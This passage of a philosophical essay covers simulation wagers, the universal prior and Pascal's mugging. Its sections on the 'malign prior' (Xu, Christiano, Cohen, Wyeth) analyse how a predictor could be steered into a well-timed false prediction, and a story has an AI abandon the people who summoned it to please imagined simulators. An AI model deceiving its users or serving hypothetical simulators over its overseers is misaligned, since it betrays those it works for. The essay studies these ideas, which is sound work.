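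In the example of giving up one happy day to volunteer, s was 0.0025. Suppose a could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 and b anywhere from 0.01 to 0.02, independently. Then a − b is between −0.01 and 0.02. With a reward or punishment of a million days, the expected gain before subtracting the cost is between −25 and 50 days. With a billion days, it is between −25,000 and 50,000. A bigger payoff widens the range but leaves one end negative and the other positive. A rule that permits any act that comes out best somewhere in the range therefore permits the person to volunteer or stay at home.

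A vague s has no such effect. If a is definitely greater than b, then a − b is positive whatever the value of s, and a large enough V makes volunteering worthwhile for every s above some positive minimum.

A person with no evidence might refuse to give even a range of probabilities, as they might for a coin about which they know nothing. The expected utility of complying is then undefined. Hájek and Jackson point out that an inequality fails when one side is undefined, so the wager's argument for complying fails. But a simulator might care about any act, including carrying an umbrella, so the missing probability also makes the expected utility of carrying one undefined. To go on making ordinary decisions, the person has to leave simulators out of the calculation, which in practice amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

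### Treating it as an ordinary small probability

The remaining option is to give the hypothesis a small probability and accept the consequences. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) puts the probability that he is in a small or unstable simulation, perhaps one that started a few minutes ago or will soon end, at about 0.1 per cent, within a factor of ten. Doubts of this size can change close decisions. One spring day he was torn between weeding his garden and reading Borges, and the slight chance that the world would end before he benefited from the weeding was a reason to read.

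Another time, while walking across an empty campus, he was about 0.3 per cent confident that he was dreaming, so he leapt into the air in case he could fly. He valued a dream flight at 100 and a failed leap while awake at −0.1, and thought he had an even chance of flying if he was dreaming. By his figures, the expected value of leaping was about 0.05 and that of walking on was −0.003.

Schwitzgebel considers the objection that a god might damn people for trying to fly. He replies that he has positive reasons to take dreams and simulations seriously but no comparable reason to believe in that god, whose existence he might give a probability of one in 10³⁰. He would give a similar probability to a god who rewards the attempt, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that such remote possibilities cancel out.

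This doesn't answer the wager, though it is a sensible way to live. If the two probabilities differ by only 1 per cent, a payoff of 10⁴⁰ turns that difference into an expected value of 10⁸. Schwitzgebel would need a rule for setting priors that either makes the probabilities exactly equal or lowers them as the stakes rise, and the best-known general rule isn't guaranteed to do either.

### The universal distribution

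If we set priors by treating all possibilities as equally likely, the result depends on how we divide them up. Huemer gives the example of a 100-mile journey that took between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration, but he has no complete method for choosing the right division.

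Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in which each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs observations as a string of ones and zeros. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program any other computer can. A long run of zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long record of coin tosses usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself. The *universal distribution* gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, which is the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

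Suppose an ordinary universe has complexity K, and the same universe inside a simulation that rewards volunteers needs 20 more bits. Their relative weight is

2⁻ᴷ / 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺²⁰⁾ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

If the simulator hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the ordinary universe gets about a million times the weight. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until the simulator acts, so no evidence before then can change that ratio. But 20 bits is only two and a half letters of plain text, and at those odds a reward of about 2,900 happy years is enough to justify giving up one day, provided no simulator punishes volunteering.

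The universal distribution gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can express. Each such hypothesis has at least one program of finite length, and a program of n bits contributes a weight of 2^-n, which is greater than zero. Anyone who adopts this prior therefore can't give a computable simulator a probability of zero, or an infinitesimal one. Some writers suspect that simulators could exploit the greater weight given to shorter programs to make themselves more probable.

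Carlsmith thinks the universal distribution may be a useful ideal, but he doubts that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, justifies this exact formula. He can defend the weaker claim that sufficiently long programs must be improbable. Because the total probability can't exceed one, no more than 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 0.001 or higher, and the same reasoning works for any threshold. But someone could accept this and still favour longer programs over shorter ones up to any finite length, so it doesn't follow that 20 extra bits should make a program a million times less probable.

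Another of his reservations is that the method excludes universes that no computer could simulate, which he sees no good reason to rule out in advance. He also notes that it searches for programs that output your observations, and these need not describe the world you are in. The shortest might run the Game of Life, a simple world of cells on a grid, until the grid happened to simulate our physics, in which case you could predict all your future observations and still be wrong about what produces them.

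### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language. In most languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But one can design a reference machine on which the second program is shorter, and someone who uses that machine may expect a one after seeing ten zeros. Carlsmith imagines rigging a machine so that its shortest programs predict that his desk is about to turn into an elephant.

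Defenders reply that any reference machine can imitate any other, given a translation program of fixed length. The weights therefore differ by at most a constant factor, and people using different machines will converge on the same predictions given enough data. Carlsmith compares this reply to a student's protest that she would have finished her homework in some finite amount of time.

The reply helps even less with the wager, because it works only if the data can distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose Ann and Ben measure program length on different machines. On Ann's, the program for a simulator that rewards volunteers is three bits shorter than the program for one that punishes them, and on Ben's it is three bits longer. Ann therefore puts the odds at 8 to 1 for reward, and Ben puts them at 8 to 1 for punishment. Nothing they observe before choosing can bring their odds closer together. Ann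 should volunteer if the payoff is large enough, but Ben should stay at home however large it is.

### Neth's dilemma

Another problem is that nobody can compute the universal distribution. Finding the shortest program for a string requires trying all the shorter programs, some of which run forever without printing anything. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. Defenders answer that one can approximate the distribution, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time and using the shortest program found.

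In 2022 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that this answer conflicts with the defence of the reference machine. He starts from a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which works for any approximation that a computer can calculate and that obeys the rules of probability. The construction uses the approximation to build an infinite sequence of bits, starting with a zero. At each step, it calculates the probabilities that the approximation gives for the next bit and adds whichever bit has a probability of one-half or less. If another zero has a probability of 0.7, for instance, it adds a one.

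A computer can produce this string, because it can calculate the approximation at each step. But the approximation gives the ten bits after the opening zero a probability of at most 1/1,024, and the whole infinite string a probability of zero. The approximation therefore rules out a computable pattern, which the universal distribution is supposed never to do.

Different approximations can assign zero probability to different patterns. When they do, the theorem guaranteeing that people with different machines will come to agree no longer applies, because it requires them to assign zero probability to the same things. More evidence might even push them toward maximal disagreement. Defenders therefore have to choose between a distribution that guarantees agreement but that nobody can calculate and a usable approximation without the guarantee.

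Neth doubts that a person or any physical machine could have a prior that no computer can calculate. If he is right, the universal distribution can't be a person's real prior, with the approximations serving only as tools for reporting it. Every usable prior then gives zero probability to some computable hypothesis, so a sceptic who gives zero to a simulator isn't unusual. But the sceptic still needs a reason to exclude that hypothesis rather than another.

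### A universal prior that demands obedience

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an unlucky choice of machine can control behaviour. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised mathematical agent, which starts with a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can tempt or threaten AIXI with an enormous payoff.

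For any policy that a computer can follow, such as always volunteering, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior". It assigns most of the weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, which they call going to hell. Every other computable environment keeps some positive weight, so the prior still counts as universal.

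Suppose the environment with hell in it has a weight of 10/11. Deviating from the policy then has an expected value of at most (10/11 × 0) + (1/11 × 1), or about 0.09. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.1. While it obeys, the environments with and without hell predict the same observations, so the weight on hell never falls. The agent may obey for its whole existence even if its actual environment contains no hell.

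*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. It recommends adding exploration, for example by having the agent sometimes act on a hypothesis sampled from its current beliefs. An agent that explored would deviate from its usual policy once, find that nothing terrible happened and revise its beliefs. People can't learn this way about a simulator that rewards them after death, because they would get the result too late to use it.

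One could reject the dogmatic prior because its reference machine is unnatural. Carlsmith worries that "natural" here means something like "simple", which the machine was supposed to define. An intuitive sense of simplicity may be enough to reject a machine with hell built into it. It helps much less in choosing between Ann's machine and Ben's, which could look equally natural and still lead to different conclusions about whether to volunteer.

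## Whether simplicity-based priors favour simulators

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal distribution can favour simulators, even though adding one to an ordinary universe makes the program longer. The shortest program that produces someone's observations might run a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If he is right, a preference for simple explanations could make p and q in the inequality (p − q)V > c large instead of tiny, and the wager might not need an enormous payoff.

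### How a short program could deceive its user

Mark Xu sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Solomonoff prior" is another name for the universal distribution. Xu calls it *malign* because it gives some weight to programs that contain agents, and those agents could use its predictions to influence whoever relies on them.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this would matter. People build a predictor that uses the universal distribution, feed it the bits recorded by a sensor, and have it predict the next ones. Those bits will come from a human who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room, so a good prediction reveals the human's conclusions a year early. If the human is deciding what software a powerful computer should run, anyone who controls the prediction can choose the software.

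Xu considers four programs that could predict what a person will type. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The third may be the shortest of these three, because the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. The universal distribution doesn't penalise it for taking longer to run. The fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

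Xu uses an invented programming language to show how a detour like this can save space. Every letter of a command must be typed ten times, but one command runs a piece of text as ordinary Python code, where typing each letter once is enough. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type that one command and put everything else in Python. Another universe might offer a similar short cut to our observations.

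The argument then runs as follows:

1. A short program generates a large universe with simple laws.
2. Life evolves there, and intelligent agents gradually take control of most of it.
3. The agents work out that their laws are simple. They conclude that a short program could run their universe and print what happens at some easily described place in it, so that by controlling the place they can influence the universal distribution.
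4. They simulate other universes and find people who are about to use the universal distribution for an important decision.
5. At the easily described place, they write out everything those people have observed so far, followed by the prediction they want the people to see.

The program that prints this record matches every past observation, so it keeps its weight until the false prediction arrives.

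According to Xu, the program contains only the laws of a universe, its starting state and a rule for reading part of it. The universe's inhabitants decide to predict accurately at first and to lie later, because this gets them what they want. The program therefore needs no separate instruction to switch to lying, so the deception does not make it longer.

The simulators have to use computing power that they could have used for something else. Xu thinks this may not deter them, since they can simulate other universes once and then influence a great many decisions.

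### Counting the bits

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells that Carlsmith also used. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written it in 6 bytes in one language. A friend of Xu's thinks those 6 bytes contain about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

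The 8 bytes are the weakest part of this estimate. They describe a square of 64 cells, a size Xu chose partly because a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever. But evolving intelligence takes far more than growing forever, and nobody has found a starting pattern that leads to intelligence.

He compares the 16 bytes with the at least one million bytes of observations he thinks it would take to establish that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the universal distribution. Any program that fits those observations has to account for all of them, whether or not it contains simulators, so the size of the number gives the simulators no advantage. They gain only if they can pick out the person's situation in fewer bytes than an ordinary program can.

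Xu suggests two ways simplicity-based priors might favour simulators. Simulators can ignore everyone who uses a reference machine on which the simulators' own universe takes a long program to describe. If the inhabitants of between one universe in a million and one in a billion use a suitable machine, concentrating on those universes saves 20 to 30 bits. Simulators can also ignore unimportant decisions, which saves another 10 bits if one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these savings multiply the simulators' weight by between a billion and a trillion.

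Wei Dai, quoted in Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), compared the programs more directly. Wyeth calls the universe where someone uses the distribution *Predictoria* and the simulators' universe *Adversaria*. Dai assumes that the two share the same laws of physics but have different starting conditions. The simulators in Adversaria build full-scale physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Each program has to specify three things, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

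| | The real Predictoria | A simulation in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Starting conditions, given those laws | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer to the place being observed | 250 bits | 240 bits |
| Total | 750 bits | 740 bits |

On these figures, the simulation has 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the weight of the real Predictoria. If the simulation's pointer were 260 bits long, the real Predictoria would outweigh it by the same factor. The table doesn't include Adversaria's civilization and its computers because they arise when the program runs. Dai also has to assume that civilizations like Predictoria's often run such simulations, or too few Adversarias will exist to compete.

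He imagines a trillion simulations running in parallel, each with roughly the weight of the original. But all the possible pointers into a universe share a fixed total weight, just as the probabilities of a lottery's outcomes add up to one. If a pointer has to pick one simulation from a list of a trillion, it needs about 40 more bits, so the whole trillion together weigh no more than a single simulation would. If the pointer gives coordinates, a trillion simulations fill a trillion locations and their combined weight does grow, but it can't exceed Adversaria's total. Wyeth told a reader that running a trillion simulations of someone certainly doesn't multiply the probability by a trillion. If Dave weighted worlds by their number of observers, the boxed AI could overcome any doubt of his by claiming more copies, but this tactic fails if he uses the universal distribution.

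### The estimates by Cohen and Christiano

The AI researcher Michael Cohen accepted that programs containing simulators would get some of the weight but doubted that they would get most of it. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he estimated how much weight these programs would lose for each thing that has to go right. He gave ranges that he thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the figure he would settle on after another hour's work.

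| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate (bits) | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not begun printing before they emerge | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control what it prints | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate the data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie at the right moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total | 96 | |

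Cohen compared this with a program that searches directly for important decisions and prints the data behind them, with no agents who could betray anyone. He estimated its length at 30 bits, with a range of 18 to 100. The direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it gets about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight.

Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison. He argued that if a short program can search universes for important decisions, an even shorter one can probably search for a conspicuous pattern that a civilization could produce on purpose, such as the sequence that occurs most often or the record of the highest-energy experiments. Agents who wanted to influence the distribution would create such a pattern. Cohen agreed that this search would save bits and lowered his estimate from 40 bits to 25, which reduced the direct program's advantage to 51 bits. His first impression was that the two kinds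 of search differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

They also disagreed about motives. The last two rows add up to 20 bits, which implies that about one civilization in a million would try to deceive anyone. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible. Cohen expected agents who thought they were inside someone's predictor to fear that a single wrong bit would get their world switched off. He therefore thought 31 out of 32 civilizations that tried to influence the output would keep it accurate.

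The largest number in the table reflects a deeper disagreement. Cohen pointed out that the instructions for running a world are separate from the instructions for printing. For every program that prints a 1 in some state, an equally long one prints a 0, and the inhabitants can't tell which of the two they are in. Christiano replied that they don't need to, because they can encode their message in pulses of light, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints every bit reversed, so it fails to match the data and loses its weight to programs that read them as intended. The inhabitants can also send the message through many channels at once to make it easy for a short program to read, whereas nobody designed an ordinary camera for that purpose.

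This is a good answer to the claim that the agents have no influence, but it doesn't show that they have more than the direct program. Cohen's range for that row is 132 bits wide, a factor of about 5 × 10³⁹ in weight, and neither he nor Christiano had a way to measure the true figure.

### Surprise at being a predictor

Wyeth used to reject the argument for another reason. He thought that if the universal distribution is the correct way to reason, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, people should accept that they probably are in one, and nobody would have deceived them. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, because he came to think the distribution is wrong in a specific way.

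The universal distribution assigns weights to programs that output a stream of observations, and its definition doesn't refer to an observer. The stream could come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust. If it comes from a sensor attached to a predictor, a program needs extra bits to specify that unusual location. A person wouldn't be surprised by the location, because anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it. Under the universal distribution, however, the location is evidence for a universe whose inhabitants take a special interest in decision-makers.

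Suppose that pointing to a decision-maker in an ordinary universe takes 60 bits more than pointing to an average patch of dust. The simulators in Adversaria simulate only decision-makers, so a program that locates a decision-maker through Adversaria avoids most of those 60 bits. If describing Adversaria takes 50 bits, the simulation hypothesis is about 10 bits shorter and gets about 1,000 times the weight. But if a reasoner takes for granted that it is a decision-maker, neither hypothesis needs the extra 60 bits. The ordinary universe is then 50 bits shorter and gets about 10¹⁵ times the weight.

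Wyeth also noticed that the simulators' advantage can't be very large. If Adversaria is full of intelligent life, a program could run it to get a short definition of intelligence, then use that definition to find the decision-maker in the ordinary universe. Pointing to a decision-maker directly therefore can't take much more code than describing Adversaria.

He compares the reasoning to an argument for intelligent design. In that argument, you might have been a rock, so it is remarkable that you are a thinking being. Perhaps a thinking being made the universe because it wanted you in it, and perhaps you should find out what it wants, in case it punishes you by overturning the order of nature. He shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists", and notes that Descartes in a sense tried to argue that. People who find the argument unconvincing can reply that only thinking beings ask why they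 exist, so finding oneself among them is no surprise, but this reply is not available under the universal distribution.

A review of Xu's article argues that any sufficiently powerful reasoner with the same blind spot is at risk, whether or not it uses the universal distribution. The review illustrates this with a story about a godlike being, the Holy One, who wakes with no memories and is told by wizards that they summoned it to save their world. It soon understands their problem but keeps wondering why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a lump of seawater. It works out which kinds of universe are simple enough to be common and what their inhabitants would simulate. Many of them would simulate the Holy One, because its choices decide the fate of a world. It therefore tries to please the simulators and forgets about helping the wizards.

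According to the reviewer, this requires a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations. One reader couldn't imagine stabbing family members because of such an argument. The reviewer answered that people already do strange things because they believe a god will send them to heaven or hell.

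### What Adversaria would have to be like

Wyeth still doubts that the argument works, because so much has to be true of both universes. Adversaria has to meet six demands:

- Its laws must be simple.
- It must evolve intelligent life by itself. If the program had to include a definition of intelligence, it could use that definition to point to the predictor in our universe and leave Adversaria out.
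- Life must evolve fairly early, because it may take many bits to specify a very late time.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have very large computers.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilizations that are trying to do the same thing.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

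The length of the list is less of a problem than it seems. Xu describes the argument as closer to claiming that one suitable universe exists than to claiming something about all universes. If one simple universe in 256 met every requirement, specifying such a universe would take 8 extra bits, which is a small amount compared with the other uncertainties. Some of the requirements also have partial answers. Xu points out that a very large number can have a very short description, so specifying a late time needn't take many bits. But only certain late times have short descriptions, and the simulators would have to be ready at one of them. The list is much more damaging to the argument if it includes a requirement that no computable universe can meet.

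### Simulating someone who uses the uncomputable

In 2024 a critic argued that the simulators in Adversaria can't look for people who use the universal distribution and see what they do, though most versions of the argument assume they can. No computer can calculate that distribution, and Adversaria is itself a computer program, so its simulators can simulate only people who use an approximation.

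A useful approximation of the universal distribution has to give an answer in reasonable time, so its designers will probably make it favour fast programs. A program that has to evolve life and then a civilization before it simulates other universes is extremely slow. On this view, the simulators can't influence the approximation, although they can predict what its users will do. They can influence the universal distribution itself, but they can't predict what someone using it will do.

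The simulators also have trouble if the approximation runs their own universe as one of its programs. Adversaria then contains a simulation of Predictoria, which contains a predictor, which contains a simulation of Adversaria. Each layer also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies, so it runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the simulators see the predictor read their message, that moment may lie far in their own past.

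Defenders reply that an agent can often predict a system without running it. For example, if ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and can exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without recreating the government and its advisers. Agents in Adversaria might likewise reason about what a predictor will do without simulating it in full.

Another reply treats the universal distribution as an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no computer can answer. The simulators run Predictoria until someone first consults the oracle, which requires no impossible calculations. They read off the observations the person is about to feed in and add the answer they want. For later consultations, they have to guess the oracle's earlier answers, which carries a penalty of one bit for every bit of those answers. Ordinary programs can't calculate those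 answers either, so they incur the same penalty.

The second reply makes the argument work in a world that contains an oracle. But nobody has an oracle, and the objection about speed still applies to any predictor anyone could build.

### Whether the fear fades

Wyeth argues that even in a world with an oracle, the suspicion of being in a simulation must eventually disappear if the world runs long enough without interference. A program for a simulation must specify when the simulators interfere, and a simplicity prior gives most of the weight to moments with short descriptions. Each such moment that passes without interference is therefore evidence against the simulators. There are only about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so these moments become rare in a long enough history.

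But this can take a very long time, as Wyeth admits. Picking out a typical second takes about 30 bits in a history of 30 years, and only about 59 bits in one as long as the age of the universe. Predictoria could keep worrying about Adversaria for many years, especially around important decisions.

Dai had suggested how the simulators could keep Predictoria suspecting that it is simulated. After interfering with a simulation, they would stop it and use the computer to start another from an untouched copy of Predictoria's history. The number of simulations that match the latest observations would therefore stay constant. He concluded that the simulations need never lose weight relative to the real Predictoria.

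Restarting can only delay the loss. Each simulation that departs from the real history at a different moment needs its own program, and all these programs share Adversaria's fixed total weight. Suppose this total is 1,000 times the weight of the real Predictoria, and the simulators spread it evenly over a million moments. If the moments pass without interference, the simulations outweigh the real world until only 1,000 moments remain. With infinitely many moments, the weight left for future interference must shrink toward zero, but the simulators can make it shrink as slowly as they like.

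Belief in a threat can also last longer than belief in a promise. Wyeth notes that an agent who obeys and gets no reward learns that the promise was false, whereas a threat might be carried out only against those who disobey. An obedient agent therefore never learns whether the threat was real, just as Leike and Hutter's agent never tested whether its hell was real.

### Rival simulators

Adversaria is unlikely to be the only universe that tries this. If simulators want opposite things, their efforts may cancel out, and they may decide not to try. The p and q in the inequality would then be equal, however large they were.

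Xu answers that the civilizations needn't be equally influential. If the simplest universe with an interested civilization has a program 10 bits shorter than the next simplest, it gets about 1,000 times the weight, and that civilization's preferences prevail. Different civilizations may also care about different decisions. If 100 of them have equal weight and conflicting aims, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give it a hundredth of the available influence without wasting any on conflict. They might also trade acausally and push in an agreed direction.

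If one universe did dominate, the argument would give the wager a reason it has lacked so far to expect rewards for one act and not its opposite. But a person would still have to identify that universe. The reference machine determines which universe has the shortest program, so Ann and Ben could find that simulators with opposite aims dominate. Xu's calculation makes this problem worse, because in it each civilization concentrates on users whose machines happen to suit it. If 100 rivals take turns at random, the simulators benefit, but a person who wants to obey doesn't know whose turn it is.

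A reader of Wyeth's post objected that learning you are in a simulation reveals nothing about what the simulators want, because the hypothesis that all universes exist fits every set of values. Wyeth replied that civilizations in universes like Adversaria might have enough in common to push in the same direction even if they failed to coordinate. That is possible, but he didn't say which direction that would be.

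Everyone could also agree not to use the universal distribution. Xu points out that if people in all universes refused to use it, the simulators would have nothing to influence and would stop trying. The agreement fails if some civilization builds a close approximation of the distribution before anyone there has thought of the problem. Choosing the reference machine at random might help too, for example by making it depend on very precise historical data. The simulators would then have to reproduce that history exactly to learn which machine to target.

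Simulators are harder to ignore than an ordinary threat. One of Wyeth's readers suggested that an agent with a good decision theory would ignore them, which would leave them with no reason to simulate it. Another replied that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before any decision theory can recommend an act. To the agent, a malign program looks like a belief about how the world works, such as the belief that most available acts will end in disaster. If the agent suspects that its beliefs are designed to manipulate it, that suspicion is another belief from the same source.

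### Reasoners who can only approximate the prior

Xu thinks the problem may be irrelevant in practice because the universal distribution is so hard to compute. Wyeth guesses that the distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", but he calls the argument that it is malign not obviously flawed. One of his readers expects that an attempt to state the argument formally would fail on one of the obstacles Wyeth describes. Wyeth's contribution is the newest of the ten in the LessWrong list *Malign Prior Arguments*, which covers 2018 to 2025 and was last edited in February 2026.

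The reader prefers a version of Solomonoff's method that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs within set limits on length and running time. As with Solomonoff's method, its total prediction error can't exceed that of the best program within those limits by more than roughly that program's length in bits. A time limit of any practical size excludes every program that simulates a universe, including those that simulate the real Predictoria or Adversaria, and leaves only programs that predict by short cuts.

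Another reader objected that one of the short cuts might itself be a reasoner with goals, and that the guarantee doesn't rule out a well-timed lie. If the total error can't exceed 1,000 bits, a program that is accurate for years and then gives the truth a probability of one in a million at a decisive moment uses only about 20 of them. This reader offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why such a limit would rule out these programs, and the other reader pointed again to the limit on total error.

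A *speed prior* penalises slow programs without excluding them, by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A universe that takes 10⁶⁰ steps to produce its first message is penalised by about 199 bits, far more than any advantage Xu or Wyeth found for the simulators. But the program for the real universe receives a similar penalty, so the programs that compete are again those that take short cuts. Xu also cites an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can find and run other programs that were not designed to be fast, and that these could be malign.

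These dangers concern what a predictor might contain, and they don't require anyone in another universe. A distant simulator can influence a limited reasoner only if the reasoner thinks about it, as the Holy One did, and gives it enough weight. A person might do so, but they can also take it as given that they are a thinking being inside the world, which corrects the mistake Wyeth identified. In the Adversaria example, that correction turned a 10-bit advantage for the simulation into a 50-bit disadvantage.

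A large enough V could still offset those 50 bits, and an agent can come to believe it is simulated for reasons that don't depend on program length. Matolcsi thinks the argument doesn't need the universal distribution, and his Oracle gave in to the aliens without relying on it.

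## Payoffs without an upper limit

In the Adversaria example, a simulator can offset the 50 bits that count against it by offering 10²⁰ happy days instead of ten. A large enough offer can offset any other fixed number of bits too. The wager therefore depends on what happens to expected utility when V can be any size.

### Infinite rewards

Suppose a simulator gives an endless afterlife, worth infinite utility, to anyone who is kind to beggars. If the probability that this simulator exists is positive and nobody punishes kindness, being kind has infinite expected utility, but so does tossing a coin and being kind only if it lands heads.

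In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) uses this point, which he credits to Antony Duff and Richard Jeffrey, to argue that Pascal's reasoning is invalid even if all his premises are true. He adds that nobody needs to toss a coin, because whatever people do, even if they go out for a beer or practise devil worship, there is some probability that they will end up wagering for God. Every act therefore has the same infinite expected utility, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to another.

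Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replied that someone who leaves it to chance whether they will believe, and loses, is back where they started. If it was rational to try once, it is rational to try again, and they will keep trying until they win, so they may as well believe now. Hájek had said in a note that losing changes nothing, since the loser still has infinite expected utility whatever they do next. Monton compares the loser to the holder of a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost.

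Monton is right about the ticket, but the loser of a coin toss can still come to believe tomorrow. He concedes that a plan to start believing in 50 years has infinite expected utility, and that an atheist's ordinary life arguably does too, if the atheist might come to believe without trying. These concessions are enough to support Hájek's objection.

This problem arises because half of ∞ is still ∞. Hájek shows that the surreal numbers, devised by the mathematician John Conway, avoid it. They include an infinite number ω, and half of ω is smaller than ω, so tossing a coin to decide whether to comply is worse than complying. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, proposes *relative utilities*, which compare outcomes by the ratios of the differences between them. A 50% chance of heaven can then count as half as good as heaven.

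Hájek doubts that repairs like the surreal numbers are faithful to Pascal, because Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, and in the surreal numbers ω + 1 is greater than ω. The newer wagers about simulators don't assume that their reward is unsurpassable, so they can use the repair. An agent should then comply if (p − q)ω > c, which is true for every finite sacrifice c if p exceeds q by any positive real number.

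Ordinary numbers are enough to calculate the expected value of a large finite reward. Suppose the reward is a million happy days, its probability is one in 1,000, and complying means giving up one happy day. The expected value is then 999 days for complying and 499.5 days for tossing a coin over whether to comply. It rises with the probability of complying, so a God who offers a large enough finite reward gives people a better reason to wager than one who offers an infinite reward.

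Finite rewards also satisfy *continuity*, an assumption of standard decision theory. Hájek and Jackson explain it with a dial that sets the probability of getting the best of three outcomes instead of the worst. At some setting, the gamble should be exactly as good as the middle outcome. If the outcomes are a billion dollars, $1 and nothing, that setting is one in a billion. If salvation, worth ∞, replaces the billion dollars, no such setting exists, because the gamble is worth more than $1 at any probability above zero and is worth nothing at zero.

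### How the mugger gets paid

Most people are less inclined to believe a promise the bigger it is, and so is Pascal at the start of Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*. He thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger keeps promises, so the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet. At those odds, the offer would have an expected value of 20 livres. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. If the chance of being paid is below one in 2,000, keeping the wallet is better.

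The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. The mugger asks how likely he is to have these powers and also keep any promise he might make, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because he answers before he hears the promise, this minimum probability applies however much the mugger offers, so the mugger can get Pascal's wallet by naming a large enough reward.

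In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) rewrite the dialogue so that Pascal sees the mugger's trick. Pascal compares it to a contest to name the higher number, which the second player always wins, and refuses to give any odds until he hears what the mugger promises.

This defence is not available to someone who uses the universal distribution, because its weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ already sets a minimum, however much time or memory the program needs. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* uses a notation from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which one arrow means raising to a power and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

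- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower with that many threes

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number written with only one more arrow than 3^^^3. Suppose that describing a mugger who can carry out the smallest threat of this kind takes 1,000 bits, and that each extra arrow adds 8 bits.

| People threatened | Prior probability | Expected deaths |
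|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | about 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 3^^3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | about 3 × 10⁻²⁹¹ |
| 3^^^3 | 2⁻¹⁰¹⁶, or about 10⁻³⁰⁶ | too many to write out |

Adding an arrow divides the probability by 256, but it can turn a 13-digit number into one too long for anyone to write down. Even a tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the last probability in the table removes only about 306 of them.

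Being more suspicious of larger threats keeps the expected number of deaths from growing without limit only if the probability that a threat against N people is true falls at least as fast as 1/N. One of Yudkowsky's readers considers someone who gives such a threat a 1/√N chance of being true. The expected number of deaths is then N/√N, or √N, which still has no limit.

Yudkowsky thinks most people would laugh at the mugger and get on with their lives. He worries about an AI that actually calculates complexities and probabilities, and would let tiny differences between them decide what it did, even with the Earth at stake. He admits he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

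### The St Petersburg game

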